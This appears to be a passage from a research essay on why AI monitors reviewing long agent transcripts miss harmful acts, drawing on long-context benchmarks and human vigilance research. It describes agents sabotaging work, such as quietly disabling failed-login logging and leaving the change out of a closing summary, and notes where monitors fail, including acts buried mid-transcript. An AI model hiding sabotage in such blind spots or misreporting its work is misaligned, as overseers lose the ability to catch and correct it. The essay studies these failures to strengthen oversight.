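In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of a long input. The finding became so well known that many later tests routinely vary the position of the evidence.

Later results are mixed. In July 2025, Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, published tests of 18 models in *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber). When the models had to find one sentence in a long text, their performance did not differ notably across the 11 positions tested. But when they had to copy a long run of repeated words containing one different word, they placed that word correctly most often when it came near the start. Martin and Roger's monitors did worst when harmful acts were in the middle. The effect of position evidently depends on the task and the model.

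### Wording, distractors and structure

Many tests of long inputs use a planted sentence that shares words with the question, so a model can find it by matching words, without much understanding of either. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this shortcut. One of its questions asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the planted sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To connect the two, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

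GPT-4o, one of the best of the 13 models, scored 99.3% on short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Eleven of the models fell to less than half their short-input scores. These results date from February 2025, and frontier models have improved since, but small open models still do poorly on long inputs. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the following scores for two small open models on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task from RULER, an older set of synthetic long-input tests.

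| Model | Test | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RULER question answering | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | RULER question answering | 85.2% | 75.4% |

The same paper proposes using the question to adjust how the model handles position. This substantially raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens, to 29.1%, but the method needs a question that points towards the answer.

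NoLiMa doesn't completely isolate the effect of wording, because 72.4% of its questions also require outside knowledge. Hong and colleagues therefore wrote eight possible answers to each of two questions and measured how similar in meaning each answer was to its question. In short inputs, the better models could find even the least similar answers. As the inputs got longer, accuracy fell faster for the less similar answers. A monitor's instructions will probably resemble the evidence very little. They might mention "weakening security", while the transcript contains a configuration setting changed from true to false.

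Models also did worse when the input contained plausible wrong answers. Hong and colleagues asked about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and added similar sentences about advice from a professor or advice that the writer no longer believed in. One such distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Agent transcripts are full of distractors for a monitor, since an agent may change dozens of settings for good reasons before changing one for a bad reason.

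All 18 models found the planted sentence more easily when Hong and colleagues shuffled the other sentences. Nobody has explained this result, and one might expect the opposite, since an out-of-place sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay. If the result holds for agent transcripts, testing a monitor on transcripts padded with shuffled fragments would overstate how well it works.

The part of the Chroma study closest to transcript review used 306 questions about long chat histories. The models answered either from the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or from an extract of about 300 tokens with only the relevant parts. All of them did better with the extract. Extended reasoning improved results with both inputs, but the models still did better with the extract. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates it needed, although they were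 there.

### Things that are missing

Some misconduct consists of leaving something out. An agent might skip a required test, fail to ask for approval or, as in the billing example, omit a change from its closing summary. Attention matches queries to the keys of tokens in the input, and a missing sentence has no tokens to match. To detect the omission, the model has to infer what should be there and then check whether it is.

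AbsenceBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can notice that a given piece of text is missing. Hong and colleagues cite it as a task that looks about as easy as finding a planted sentence but that models also do worse on as the input gets longer. A monitor's job is harder because it isn't given a list of what the agent should have done. It can sometimes make one from the task instructions, but only for steps they mention or clearly imply.

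### Too little practice on long inputs

Guard models are trained on short texts, so they get little practice at finding one harmful passage among thousands of harmless ones. The length of training inputs also matters for BlockSearch, which Gollapudi and colleagues trained on collections of 256 documents. Its accuracy collapsed once the input was more than about ten times that long. MSA-4B, which was trained on much longer inputs, still answered 16.0% of the web-search questions correctly with 10,000 documents, compared with BlockSearch's 0.2%. But MSA-4B is also about seven times as large, so training may not explain the whole difference.

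If monitors overlooked things mainly because they lacked practice, training on long transcripts should help. Martin and Roger tried this with GPT-4.1, using monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens. Training on transcripts with one-line attacks greatly improved detection of very similar attacks, but didn't improve detection of the subtler firewall attacks by a statistically significant amount. Training on artificial company records, in which the model had to find spending that broke an approval policy, helped slightly with the obvious attacks and made detection of the firewall attacks worse.

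The model probably learned to spot a particular kind of out-of-place command. More varied training might still give better results, but a developer would need many long transcripts with reliable labels, and labelling them means solving the same problem the monitor is supposed to solve.

### Why finding a planted fact is not enough

Context windows have grown quickly. Anthropic made million-token windows generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, as Willison noted. Developers often support claims about long windows with needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model has to find a fact (the needle) planted in a long, unrelated text. Near-perfect scores are common. RULER extends these tests with several kinds of needle and other synthetic tasks.

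*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticises such tests because the needle is unrelated to the surrounding text, which makes it easier to find, and because the evidence is only about a sentence long. A good score on them can also be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. MSA-4B scored almost perfectly on RULER's needle tests but only 16.0% on the web-search questions, even though it was built to handle inputs of that length. The web-search questions were harder because the collection contained many documents that nearly answered each one.

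The question in a needle test also names what the model should look for. In the billing example, an equivalent question would be "Did the agent turn off the setting that records failed logins?" A monitor gets no such hint. The evidence is also spread across the task, the edit and the closing summary. If the monitor had an independent 90% chance of taking each one into account, it would take all three into account about 73% of the time.

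Even then, it would have to decide whether the change was acceptable, and Du and colleagues show that a model can have all the facts and still reach the wrong answer. A monitor needs a high needle score, because a low one is good evidence that it will miss things, but a high score is only weak evidence that it won't.

Testers can learn more by asking for the evidence as well as the answer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the planted sentences that support their answers. Testers could likewise require a monitor to give the number of the message that prompted each flag. They could then see when it flagged a harmful transcript because of a harmless action and missed the harmful one.

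### The model "fatigue index"

Some researchers describe the decline as something that builds up while a model works. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, propose a "fatigue index" that combines three measurements, taken as the model writes:

- how much attention the last layer gives to the first 64 tokens of the prompt;
- how far the model's internal state has moved from its state at the end of the prompt;
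- how uncertain the model is about the next token, with a penalty for both unusually high and unusually low uncertainty.

The nine open models tested had 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier monitors have. Prompts were at most 2,048 tokens long, and replies were at most 120 tokens.

The index does measure something besides length. On one dataset, it separated the most repetitive quarter of the outputs from the rest with an AUC of 0.98. But uncertainty alone had an AUC of 0.95, and repetitive text tends to have low uncertainty almost by definition. Attention to the prompt has the largest weight in the index, yet its AUC was 0.31, worse than guessing. Attention to the prompt should also fall as the text gets longer, because more tokens share the attention.

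Marwah and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe the index as a detector of long text generation rather than a general measure of reliability, and they didn't test whether it predicts factual errors or failures to follow instructions. They also call "cognitive fatigue" an analogy. *Chatsparent*, an earlier demonstration by Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), tried four ways of reducing the index, such as repeating the prompt. The index fell from 0.36 to between 0.31 and 0.34, but the published comparison covers a single prompt and doesn't report whether the answers improved.

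None of this shows that a monitor becomes less able to notice harmful acts as it works. The index measures what happens while a model writes, but a monitor that reads 800,000 tokens and replies "true" or "false" writes almost nothing.

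## Why people miss more the longer they watch

In 1943, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators watched a screen for blips during long patrols. They had extensive training and good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on.

Mackworth recreated the job in a laboratory with a blank clock face. A pointer moved round it one step each second and occasionally jumped two steps, which represented a submarine. Observers watched for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. The jumps were easy to see, yet detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly after that. Mackworth published the results in 1948, and psychologists have since found the same pattern in many other tasks.

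*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter from the US National Academies, reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. These figures are group averages. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow the smooth group curve, so an operator can't assume that a particular reviewer will be reliable for 15 minutes and unreliable after 35.

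### Tasks that make the decline worse

The event rate, or how often items appear, strongly affects performance, even though most items need no response. When items come faster, people detect signals more slowly and less accurately, and their performance usually declines more steeply over time. This happens even when the proportion of signals stays the same, so it isn't just a result of signals becoming rarer relative to other items.

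Faint or brief signals are also harder to keep detecting. People notice more signals when each one lasts longer, up to about four seconds. In one experiment with pulses of sound, making every pulse louder halfway through the session helped people detect more signals for the rest of it. People do worse when signals come at irregular times or in unpredictable places.

Psychologists have long thought that memory load matters too. Some tasks show the observer everything needed for the judgement, such as two lines to compare, while others require the observer to compare each item with a remembered standard. Raja Parasuraman tested both kinds in 1979, in an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe. Listeners heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which needed no remembered standard. Others heard a series of tones and listened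 for one slightly louder than usual. Hits and false positives fell in all four groups, but sensitivity (d′) fell only among people who had to remember the usual loudness and heard 30 sounds a minute.

The response deadline may explain part of the apparent effect of memory. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (2018), Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues showed 57 students 1,200 pairs of coloured letters over 40 minutes. One group had to spot pairs that didn't match, and the other had to spot a combination they had memorised. The researchers first adjusted how long the letters stayed on screen so that both groups started at a similar level. Detection then fell by about the same amount in each group. When the researchers counted responses slower than 1.5 seconds as misses, the memory group scored lower overall because consulting memory took longer, but its performance still didn't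 decline more steeply than the other group's.

In a 2026 experiment, remembering a standard even seemed to help. For *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, Curley, Rhodes and colleagues had 30 adults compare pairs of lines either with each other or with a remembered length. They expected more false positives in the memory task but found more in the side-by-side one. Their computer simulations suggest that holding the right length in mind prepared people for the next pair. Remembering a standard therefore doesn't reliably make monitoring harder, and its effect seems to depend on the time available and the kind of judgement.

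The evidence on complexity is just as mixed. When observers watched three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. But in other experiments, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline. They still missed many signals, so a steady hit rate doesn't mean a reviewer is catching most of the harm.

### Too much work or too little

Psychologists disagree about whether keeping watch demands too much of people or too little. According to the resource-depletion theory, attention draws on a limited supply of mental resources, and a continuous watch uses them faster than they can recover. People do find watching tiring. They rate its mental workload higher than that of mental arithmetic, and in one study their fatigue ratings more than doubled in 40 minutes.

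If the theory is right, harder tasks should produce steeper declines. Parasuraman's experiment is some of the best evidence that they do, since sensitivity fell only in the most demanding condition. But Gartenberg and colleagues' results make it less clear that memory was responsible.

It is also unclear which resource runs out. In *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) favour a physical explanation. Blood carries glucose to the brain, and blood flow to regions involved in attention slows as performance declines. Cells next to the neurons also hold a limited reserve of glycogen, a stored form of glucose, which demanding work could use up.

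In an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues, people got worse at a task over two hours, but their performance recovered without a rest when the researchers offered them an incentive. That recovery is hard to reconcile with a simple version of depletion. Depletion could still explain it if the brain saves its glycogen for short bursts of effort that seem worthwhile. Hemmerich and colleagues consider that possible, but say researchers have yet to show that these reserves cause the decline.

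Underload theories assume the opposite, that watching is too monotonous to hold people's attention. In the mindlessness theory, people begin to respond automatically and stop engaging with the task. The mind-wandering theory adds that their attention moves to their own thoughts. Both theories predict that a more engaging task should reduce the decline.

*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes recent experiments by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues that support this prediction. When people were more motivated or interested, their minds wandered less as time went on, they did less media multitasking, and their performance fell less.

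Thoughts about other things also become more common during a watch, as the mind-wandering theory predicts. A simple depletion theory predicts that they become rarer, because they need mental resources too. But underload theories have trouble explaining why watching feels so stressful, and why making a task harder sometimes makes the decline worse. Mind-wandering could result from finding the task difficult, as well as cause people to miss signals.

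Both sides could be right about different tasks. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study in which performance declined markedly under low and high mental load but held steady under intermediate load. Later studies have not always reproduced this result.

Rann and Almor (2025) varied demand differently in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, by presenting items sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly. Across two experiments, 123 people followed a moving target in a driving simulator while responding to some items and ignoring others. The decline should appear mainly at the fast pace if overload causes it, and mainly at the slow pace if boredom does. If people are shifting effort to the task they think is more worthwhile, performance might improve on one task while it gets worse on the other.

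The results didn't fit any one of these patterns. Declines began at different times on different measures, especially with fast items, and Rann and Almor concluded that all three explanations had some merit. They may be right, but a combination of theories that can explain almost any result is hard to test.

### Losing control of attention

Resource-control theory, which Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015, tries to reconcile overload and underload. In this theory, a person's total mental resources stay the same during a watch. The mind tends to wander, and people keep their resources on the task through executive control, the ability to direct their thinking towards a goal. This control weakens over time, so more resources go to unrelated thoughts. Performance suffers once too few are left for the task. An easy task requires fewer resources, so a person can sometimes daydream a little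 without missing anything.

If the theory is right, control and vigilance should decline together, and people whose control weakens most should miss the most signals. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, with 617 people, 589 of whom were included in the analysis. For 33 minutes, participants reported which way the middle arrow in a row of five was pointing and ignored the other four, which sometimes pointed the opposite way. The extra time and errors those arrows caused measured how well people controlled their attention. On a fifth of the trials, the middle arrow was slightly too high or too low, and participants had to notice this and press a different key.

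Control weakened and people noticed fewer displaced arrows. Detection fell more among the third of participants whose control weakened most than among the third whose control didn't weaken. A similar difference appeared in a separate dataset of 340 people.

But the two declines were only weakly correlated (r = −0.14), so the change in control accounted for only about 2% of the differences in how much people's detection declined. The measure of that change was unreliable, so the true relation could be stronger. Even so, people whose control didn't weaken still noticed fewer displaced arrows as time went on, which is a problem for a theory that makes weaker control the main cause. The theory also needs a better account of why control weakens. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people switch to less effortful ways of working once they learn that signals are rare, which is close to saying that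 they decide the effort isn't worth it.

### Effort that no longer seems worthwhile

According to opportunity-cost theory, this decision is the main cause. While people work on one task, they can't use the same mental abilities for something else, such as planning their evening. They weigh the two, often without realising it, and put less effort into the task when the alternative seems more valuable. On this account, no mental resource has run out, so a good enough reason to continue should restore performance, as it did in Hopstaken's experiment.

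A reward doesn't always prevent the decline, however. In an earlier study by Esterman's group, people who earned money or time off for good performance did better overall but declined just as quickly as people who earned nothing. Depletion could explain this, but so could falling motivation. If each correct response earns a small amount, people have less left to win as the task goes on, and so less reason to keep trying.

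Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) kept the stakes constant in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* to separate the two explanations. Participants watched pictures that changed about every 0.8 seconds and had to press a key for each city but not for the occasional mountain. They began each paid task with $18. In one version, each mistaken press at a mountain cost them 25 cents. In the other, they would lose the full $18 for a mistake on a single mountain, which they believed could appear at any time. It always came after ten minutes, and the analysis covered only that period. Performance in this version should hold up if the opportunity-cost theory is right, because the whole sum remains at stake, but should still decline if the depletion theory is right.

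Each experiment had 17 or 18 participants in the analysis, and everyone did two tasks. The table shows the average change in d′ per minute.

| First task | Change in d′ | Second task | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| One large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No reward | −0.105 | One large loss | −0.003 |
| One large loss | −0.033 | One large loss | +0.017 |

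A decline of 0.08 a minute lowers d′ by 0.8 in ten minutes, which is a substantial loss. The decline disappeared in all three experiments that put the large-loss task second. This is strong evidence that depletion does not always cause the decline.

When the large-loss task came first, performance fell sharply in one experiment, but in another the decline was too small to distinguish from no change. Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar task is more demanding and may use up resources until people have had some practice. If so, stakes and depletion both matter. The difference between the experiments could also be partly chance, because each had so few participants.

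The results also may not apply well to long watches, because the task lasted only ten minutes and kept people pressing a key almost constantly, while Mackworth's observers mostly waited. Mackworth found that urging observers to be especially attentive made no difference, but that a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline. A call gives little rest, so its effect counts against depletion. Theories based on motivation make it hard to explain why urging failed, although encouragement may be a much weaker incentive than $18.

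The main weakness of opportunity-cost theory is that researchers rarely measure how much a person values the alternatives. Without that measurement, they can explain a decline afterwards by saying that something else must have seemed more worthwhile. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory accounts for all the evidence, and expect progress to come from working out how control, motivation, mind-wandering and the limits of the brain interact.

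### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

Psychologists also disagree about whether people miss more signals because their sensitivity falls or because their criterion becomes stricter. A third possibility is that people have lapses, during which they take in nothing from the display because they have looked away or are thinking about something else.

The disagreement began as soon as researchers applied signal detection theory to vigilance. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people's criterion became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that their sensitivity fell. As Klein and Feltmate note, people had to respond every five seconds in Mackworth and Taylor's experiments but about once a minute or less in Broadbent and Gregory's. Parasuraman's later work suggested that sensitivity fell only in fast tasks that required people to remember a standard. In 1995, See and colleagues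 combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority, including many slower tasks and tasks without a remembered standard.

Many of those falls in sensitivity may be growing caution, hidden because false positives were already near zero and could hardly drop further. Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested this in 2016 by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words were ordinary objects, which hardly anyone mistook for animals. For the other group, some were animals without four legs, which produced more false positives. When the researchers compared responses to the four-legged animals and these similar animals, they found a stricter criterion but no loss of sensitivity, whereas sensitivity appeared to fall when they included all the easy words.

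The choice of measure can also create a false result. McCarley and colleagues showed in simulations that A′, a common substitute for d′, falls when people become more cautious, even if their true sensitivity stays the same. Gartenberg and colleagues found a small fall in A′ along with a large rise in caution, so some or all of that fall could reflect the rise in caution rather than a loss of sensitivity.

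Lapses in attention further complicate the calculation. Suppose a reviewer who is paying attention flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. Later, the reviewer takes in nothing from a fifth of the transcripts and passes all of those. The hit rate falls to 72% and the false-positive rate to 4%. From these rates, d′ seems to have fallen from 2.93 to 2.33 and c to have risen from 0.18 to 0.58, but neither has changed for the transcripts the reviewer took in.

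Researchers can separate the three causes by varying the strength of the signals. A lapse makes people miss even the most obvious signals. A stricter criterion means a signal has to be stronger before people report it, and a loss of sensitivity makes their responses depend less sharply on its strength. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found evidence of all three. When other researchers applied it to a larger dataset, the evidence for lost sensitivity disappeared, and lapses explained the results instead. In a 2026 paper cited by Lupiáñez and colleagues, McCarley and colleagues also reported changes in caution, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity.

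The newer evidence therefore points mainly to stricter criteria for reporting a signal and to lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate still caution against ruling out a loss of sensitivity in some tasks. They recommend repeating the older comparisons of task types with methods that avoid these false results.

For someone organising review, the cause determines what will help:

- **If reviewers lose sensitivity,** they need clearer evidence or an easier comparison. In the billing example, software could show the original task beside each edit, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
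- **If their criterion becomes stricter,** they can flag more doubtful cases for someone else to check, at the cost of more false positives. Part of the change may come from learning how rare signals are. Craig found support for this in a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies.
- **If they have lapses,** someone has to look at the material again. A more lenient criterion won't help with a line that the reviewer never took in. In the example above, the hit rate can't rise above 80% while the reviewer passes a fifth of the transcripts without taking them in.

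### From the clock test to a transcript

The double jump on Mackworth's clock lasted only a moment and observers couldn't see it again, whereas the login change in message 96 stays in the transcript. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals remain in view, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that people also do better when they control the pace. A tired reader can slow down, reread a passage or return to the instructions, so fatigue might at first slow reading with little change in the hit rate.

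But rereading helps only if the reader has some reason to go back. Someone who scrolls past message 96 while thinking about something else won't know they missed anything. Readers who control the pace can also skim. In Gartenberg and colleagues' experiment, eye tracking showed that people became less likely to look at both letters as the session went on, even though they usually needed both to answer correctly. A transcript reader under pressure to finish could similarly skip material.

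Transcripts are also more meaningful than jumps of a pointer, and a miss can have serious consequences, which may help people stay vigilant. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which the sensitivity of people examining mammograms for signs of cancer didn't fall over time. The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the decline occurs largely because people in laboratory experiments have to keep watch with no reason to care about the task. But the decline can also occur in real work. Drivers supervising automated cars become worse at detecting critical events, and studies of surveillance and military monitoring have found similar declines.

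Security analysts probably do the work most similar to transcript review. They have to investigate every alert about suspicious activity on a computer network, though most are false alarms. Guidetti and colleagues report that the task is easy at first but that mistakes accumulate as analysts continue. However, analysts work through separate alerts, while a transcript reviewer has to connect events that may be far apart in one long record.

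A reviewer would need several days to read a 500,000-token transcript. A night's sleep may restore the reviewer's attention, but by the last day the reviewer may have forgotten the exact instructions in message 2 or an edit read on the first morning. The experiments described here lasted from ten minutes to several hours, and people could usually judge each item within seconds, so the results can't show how much a reviewer would miss by forgetting earlier parts of the transcript.

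## Which parts of vigilance theory apply to AI monitors

AI monitors get worse on longer inputs, and there are three plausible views of how this relates to the vigilance decrement in people. Models might undergo something like fatigue. Human and model performance might decline in similar patterns for different reasons, in which case the human research would still help with planning reviews. Or the theory might not apply at all, because a fresh call to a model keeps nothing from earlier work.

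### The case for each view

The fatigue view is most convincing when a model works through a long session and its own output becomes part of its input. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 100-turn dialogues that required keeping track of things such as warehouse stock. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the difficulty stayed constant. Replacing the dialogue so far with a short, correct summary of the current state at each turn raised accuracy by 52 to 59 percentage points. A worker who tires during a shift and recovers after a break would show a similar pattern. Supporters of this view can also cite the "fatigue index" of Marwah and colleagues, which tracks changes inside a model as it writes.

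One view is that only the performance curves of people and models are alike. Hemmerich and colleagues treat vigilance as a state of mind that researchers infer from performance, so a similar decline in a model could have a different cause. But people and models both have to find a few harmful acts among many harmless ones. Someone planning a review can therefore borrow psychologists' questions, such as whether a low hit rate comes from caution, without assuming that a model needs rest. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, uses vigilance research this way, as a source of hypotheses about models.

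Mao also gives the main reason to think the theory itself doesn't apply: human vigilance depends on attention and physiology, and has "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor". Using a model doesn't change its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so if an operator sends each transcript in a separate call, the model processes the thousandth the same way as the first. The operator could even stop the computation halfway through a transcript, save the intermediate results and resume a week later without affecting the verdict.

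A model is stateless between separate calls, but within a call it builds up internal representations of the transcript as it reads, and its verdict depends on them. How much of vigilance theory applies may therefore depend on whether the operator has the model read a long transcript in one call or splits it across several.

### Time, items, length and rarity

As an ordinary watch goes on, a person spends more time on the task, sees more items, has more to remember and learns how rare the signals are. These factors usually change together and are hard to separate in experiments. With an AI monitor, the operator's setup determines which of them can have an effect.

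| | One long transcript | Many transcripts in one context | A fresh call for each transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | No effect by itself | No effect by itself | No effect by itself |
| Items already seen | Earlier steps of the same run | Earlier transcripts and the verdicts on them | Nothing from other transcripts |
| Length of input | Grows with the run | Grows with every transcript | Depends only on the current transcript |
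| Rarity of harm | Known from training and the prompt | Also suggested by earlier cases | Known from training and the prompt |

Using a fresh call for each transcript prevents other transcripts from influencing the monitor, but a single transcript may still be 500,000 tokens long. Operators can also unintentionally reintroduce that influence by adding similar past cases to the prompt or retraining a monitor on its own verdicts.

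### Measurements that carry over

Sensitivity, criterion and prevalence apply to models just as they do to people, because they describe decisions about cases whose true status the tester knows, and their definitions don't involve attention or tiredness. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the usual formulas for d′ and c to study when models take action, counting action as a hit when the model should act and as a false alarm when it shouldn't.

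In some ways, models are easier to measure than people. A tester can give a model the same transcript a hundred times in separate calls, with no memory carried between them. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that testers can also ask for confidence ratings and treat each level as a separate threshold. A slope below 1 in a plot of z(H) against z(F) across those thresholds indicates that suspicion varies more among harmful cases than among harmless ones, so the simple formula for d′ doesn't quite fit.

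The pitfalls also apply to AI monitors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others with increasingly detailed accounts of the checks behind them. The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, whatever the explanation. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96% for the most affected model, while it barely changed for two Claude Opus models.

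Chen, Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a change in criterion, which it probably was. But hits near 100% had almost no room to rise, so the same results could hide a loss of sensitivity. Vigilance experiments have the opposite problem when false positives start near zero and have almost no room to fall. These models also rejected more, which is the opposite of the usual human pattern, since people tend to report fewer signals as a watch goes on.

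### Depletion and restarts

According to resource-depletion theory, keeping watch uses up a mental resource in people. If reading did something similar to a model, the model should do worst on the material it reads last, and a restart should restore its performance. Extra reasoning should lower performance, or at least not improve it.

Martin and Roger's monitors did worst in the middle of a transcript, which doesn't fit the prediction that they would do worst on the latest material, although they also missed some acts near the end. When Martin and Roger cut off a transcript straight after an obvious act, monitors could find it, so reading the earlier material hadn't made them unable to notice it. More reasoning usually helped, which also counts against depletion.

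An experiment by Marwah and colleagues suggests that prompt length affects a model's attention immediately. The model's attention to the start of the prompt was close to zero from the beginning of its reply when the context was 1,446 tokens long, but stayed much higher when it was 192 tokens long. If fatigue were the cause, attention should have started at a similar level in both cases and then fallen as the model wrote.

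Restarts help models in some tasks, but they also change what the model reads. In another experiment, Şenol gave models 48 maths problems one piece at a time. At each step, the model saw all the information so far, either with or without its own earlier replies. Removing the replies raised GPT-4o mini's final success rate from 69% to 90% and Mistral 7B's from 6% to 35%. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose from 85% to 96%, which could have been chance.

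The most likely explanation is that the models built on their own premature or mistaken answers, although removing those answers also shortened the input. The correct summaries in the 100-turn dialogues shortened the input, removed old errors and supplied the right state all at once, so Şenol treats them as a test of a remedy, not of a cause. Restarting a model also differs from resting a person because it changes the input, whereas a rested person returns to the same job with the same memories.

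*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models gave uncertain answers too early in long searches. Controlling what stayed in their context helped, as did generating several answers and rejecting some. But these models were carrying out tasks. A monitor that reads one transcript and replies "true" or "false" has no earlier replies to discard, so a restart can help it only by changing what it reads.

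If an operator restarts a monitor but gives it the previous suspicion score, the old judgement may still influence the new one. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked models to estimate risks to intensive-care patients. With the current evidence held fixed, raising the earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points.

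### Boredom, control and effort

Underload theories are harder to apply to models. A bored person can look away or daydream, but a model processes every token in its input. Even so, Martin and Roger's monitors missed some obvious acts in long transcripts, which resembles a human lapse of attention. A tester could check whether monotony contributes by comparing repetitive and varied padding of the same length.

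Resource-control theory holds that control weakens during a watch. The nearest equivalent in a model would be the instructions losing influence as more text accumulates. If that happens, reminders should help. In Martin and Roger's tests, reminders helped with obvious acts but not with the subtler firewall attacks. Some of the instructions already came after the transcript, close to the verdict, so distance from the instructions is unlikely to be the whole problem.

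A reminder may also help just by telling the monitor what to look for. Xu tested monitors on two-line exchanges in which the assistant gave a detail of obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type for a delivery address. Nine models averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy, although a 20-line program got every case right. Adding one sentence about checking the kind of detail raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The monitors had read almost nothing beforehand, so a long watch did not cause these misses. A tester should check whether a reminder helps just as much on short transcripts before concluding that it restores a monitor's attention.

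Opportunity-cost theory may apply to monitors, even though a monitor has nothing else it could be doing, because training may have taught it to save effort. Opus 4.6 left a larger thinking budget unused. If monitors do save effort, saying in the prompt that a single miss would have serious consequences might help, particularly on long transcripts. This would be easy to test and would be the closest equivalent of the experiments in which people risked losing $18.

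Vigilance also depends on arousal, which Hemmerich and colleagues define as a physiological state of readiness to react. Models have nothing comparable, so findings about sleep or caffeine don't apply to them.

### After a run of harmless cases

People may flag less once they learn that signals are rare, and this can be perfectly rational. For a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who counts a miss and a false positive as equally bad, the best criterion is

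c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the prevalence. If d′ is 3 and half the cases are harmful, the best c is 0, which gives a hit rate of 93%. If 1% are harmful, the best c is 1.53, and the hit rate is only 49%. The reviewer tells harmful cases from harmless ones equally well in both situations. For sabotage, an operator would normally count a miss as much worse than a false positive and want a lower criterion.

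Models respond when the prompt states how common something is. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked open models whether a person or an AI had written each German text in a set. Raising the stated share of one kind from 20% to 80% mainly moved the criterion and had little effect on d′. This raised the stated odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would have changed its odds by a factor of 16. Models with only pretraining changed theirs by less, and most of the versions with further training changed theirs by more. A monitor whose prompt describes sabotage as extremely rare could therefore become more reluctant to flag it than the stated rate justifies.

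Learning about rarity from earlier cases seems to work differently. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models whether code was ready for use, comments were appropriate or meals were healthy. The models judged each item either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 other judgements. Temkit describes the overall effect as a drift towards "no". But the formula in the paper, the measured token probabilities and the example answers all show models approving more after any kind of history:

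| Earlier judgements | Change in approvals compared with a fresh conversation |
|---|---|
| 90% rejections | +11 percentage points |
| Half and half | +10 points |
| 90% approvals | +5 points |

A run of good items made the models somewhat less likely to object, but a run of bad items had a larger effect. If the models had been learning how rare bad items were, the run of good items should have had the larger effect. Answers shifted about twice as much on items where a model's answers varied across fresh conversations as on items where it always gave the same answer. This is worrying for monitoring because subtle sabotage is likely to be among the uncertain cases.

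Earlier cases may influence a model in two ways at once. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of past cases separately from their recorded outcomes and found that the two had opposite effects. It also cites work in which models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones. Similarly, a series of ordinary transcripts could make a slightly odd one stand out, while the "harmless" verdicts on those transcripts could make the monitor more likely to pass it.

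### Three experiments that would decide between the views

Each experiment should measure hits and false positives on the same target transcripts, with enough harmless transcripts to calculate d′ and c. The table shows what each view predicts.

| Comparison | Models show fatigue | Only the curves are alike | The theory doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier transcripts kept in context or fresh calls | d′ falls with each transcript judged, even at equal length | d′ falls with length, whether or not the monitor judged the earlier text | d′ falls with length, whether or not the monitor judged the earlier text |
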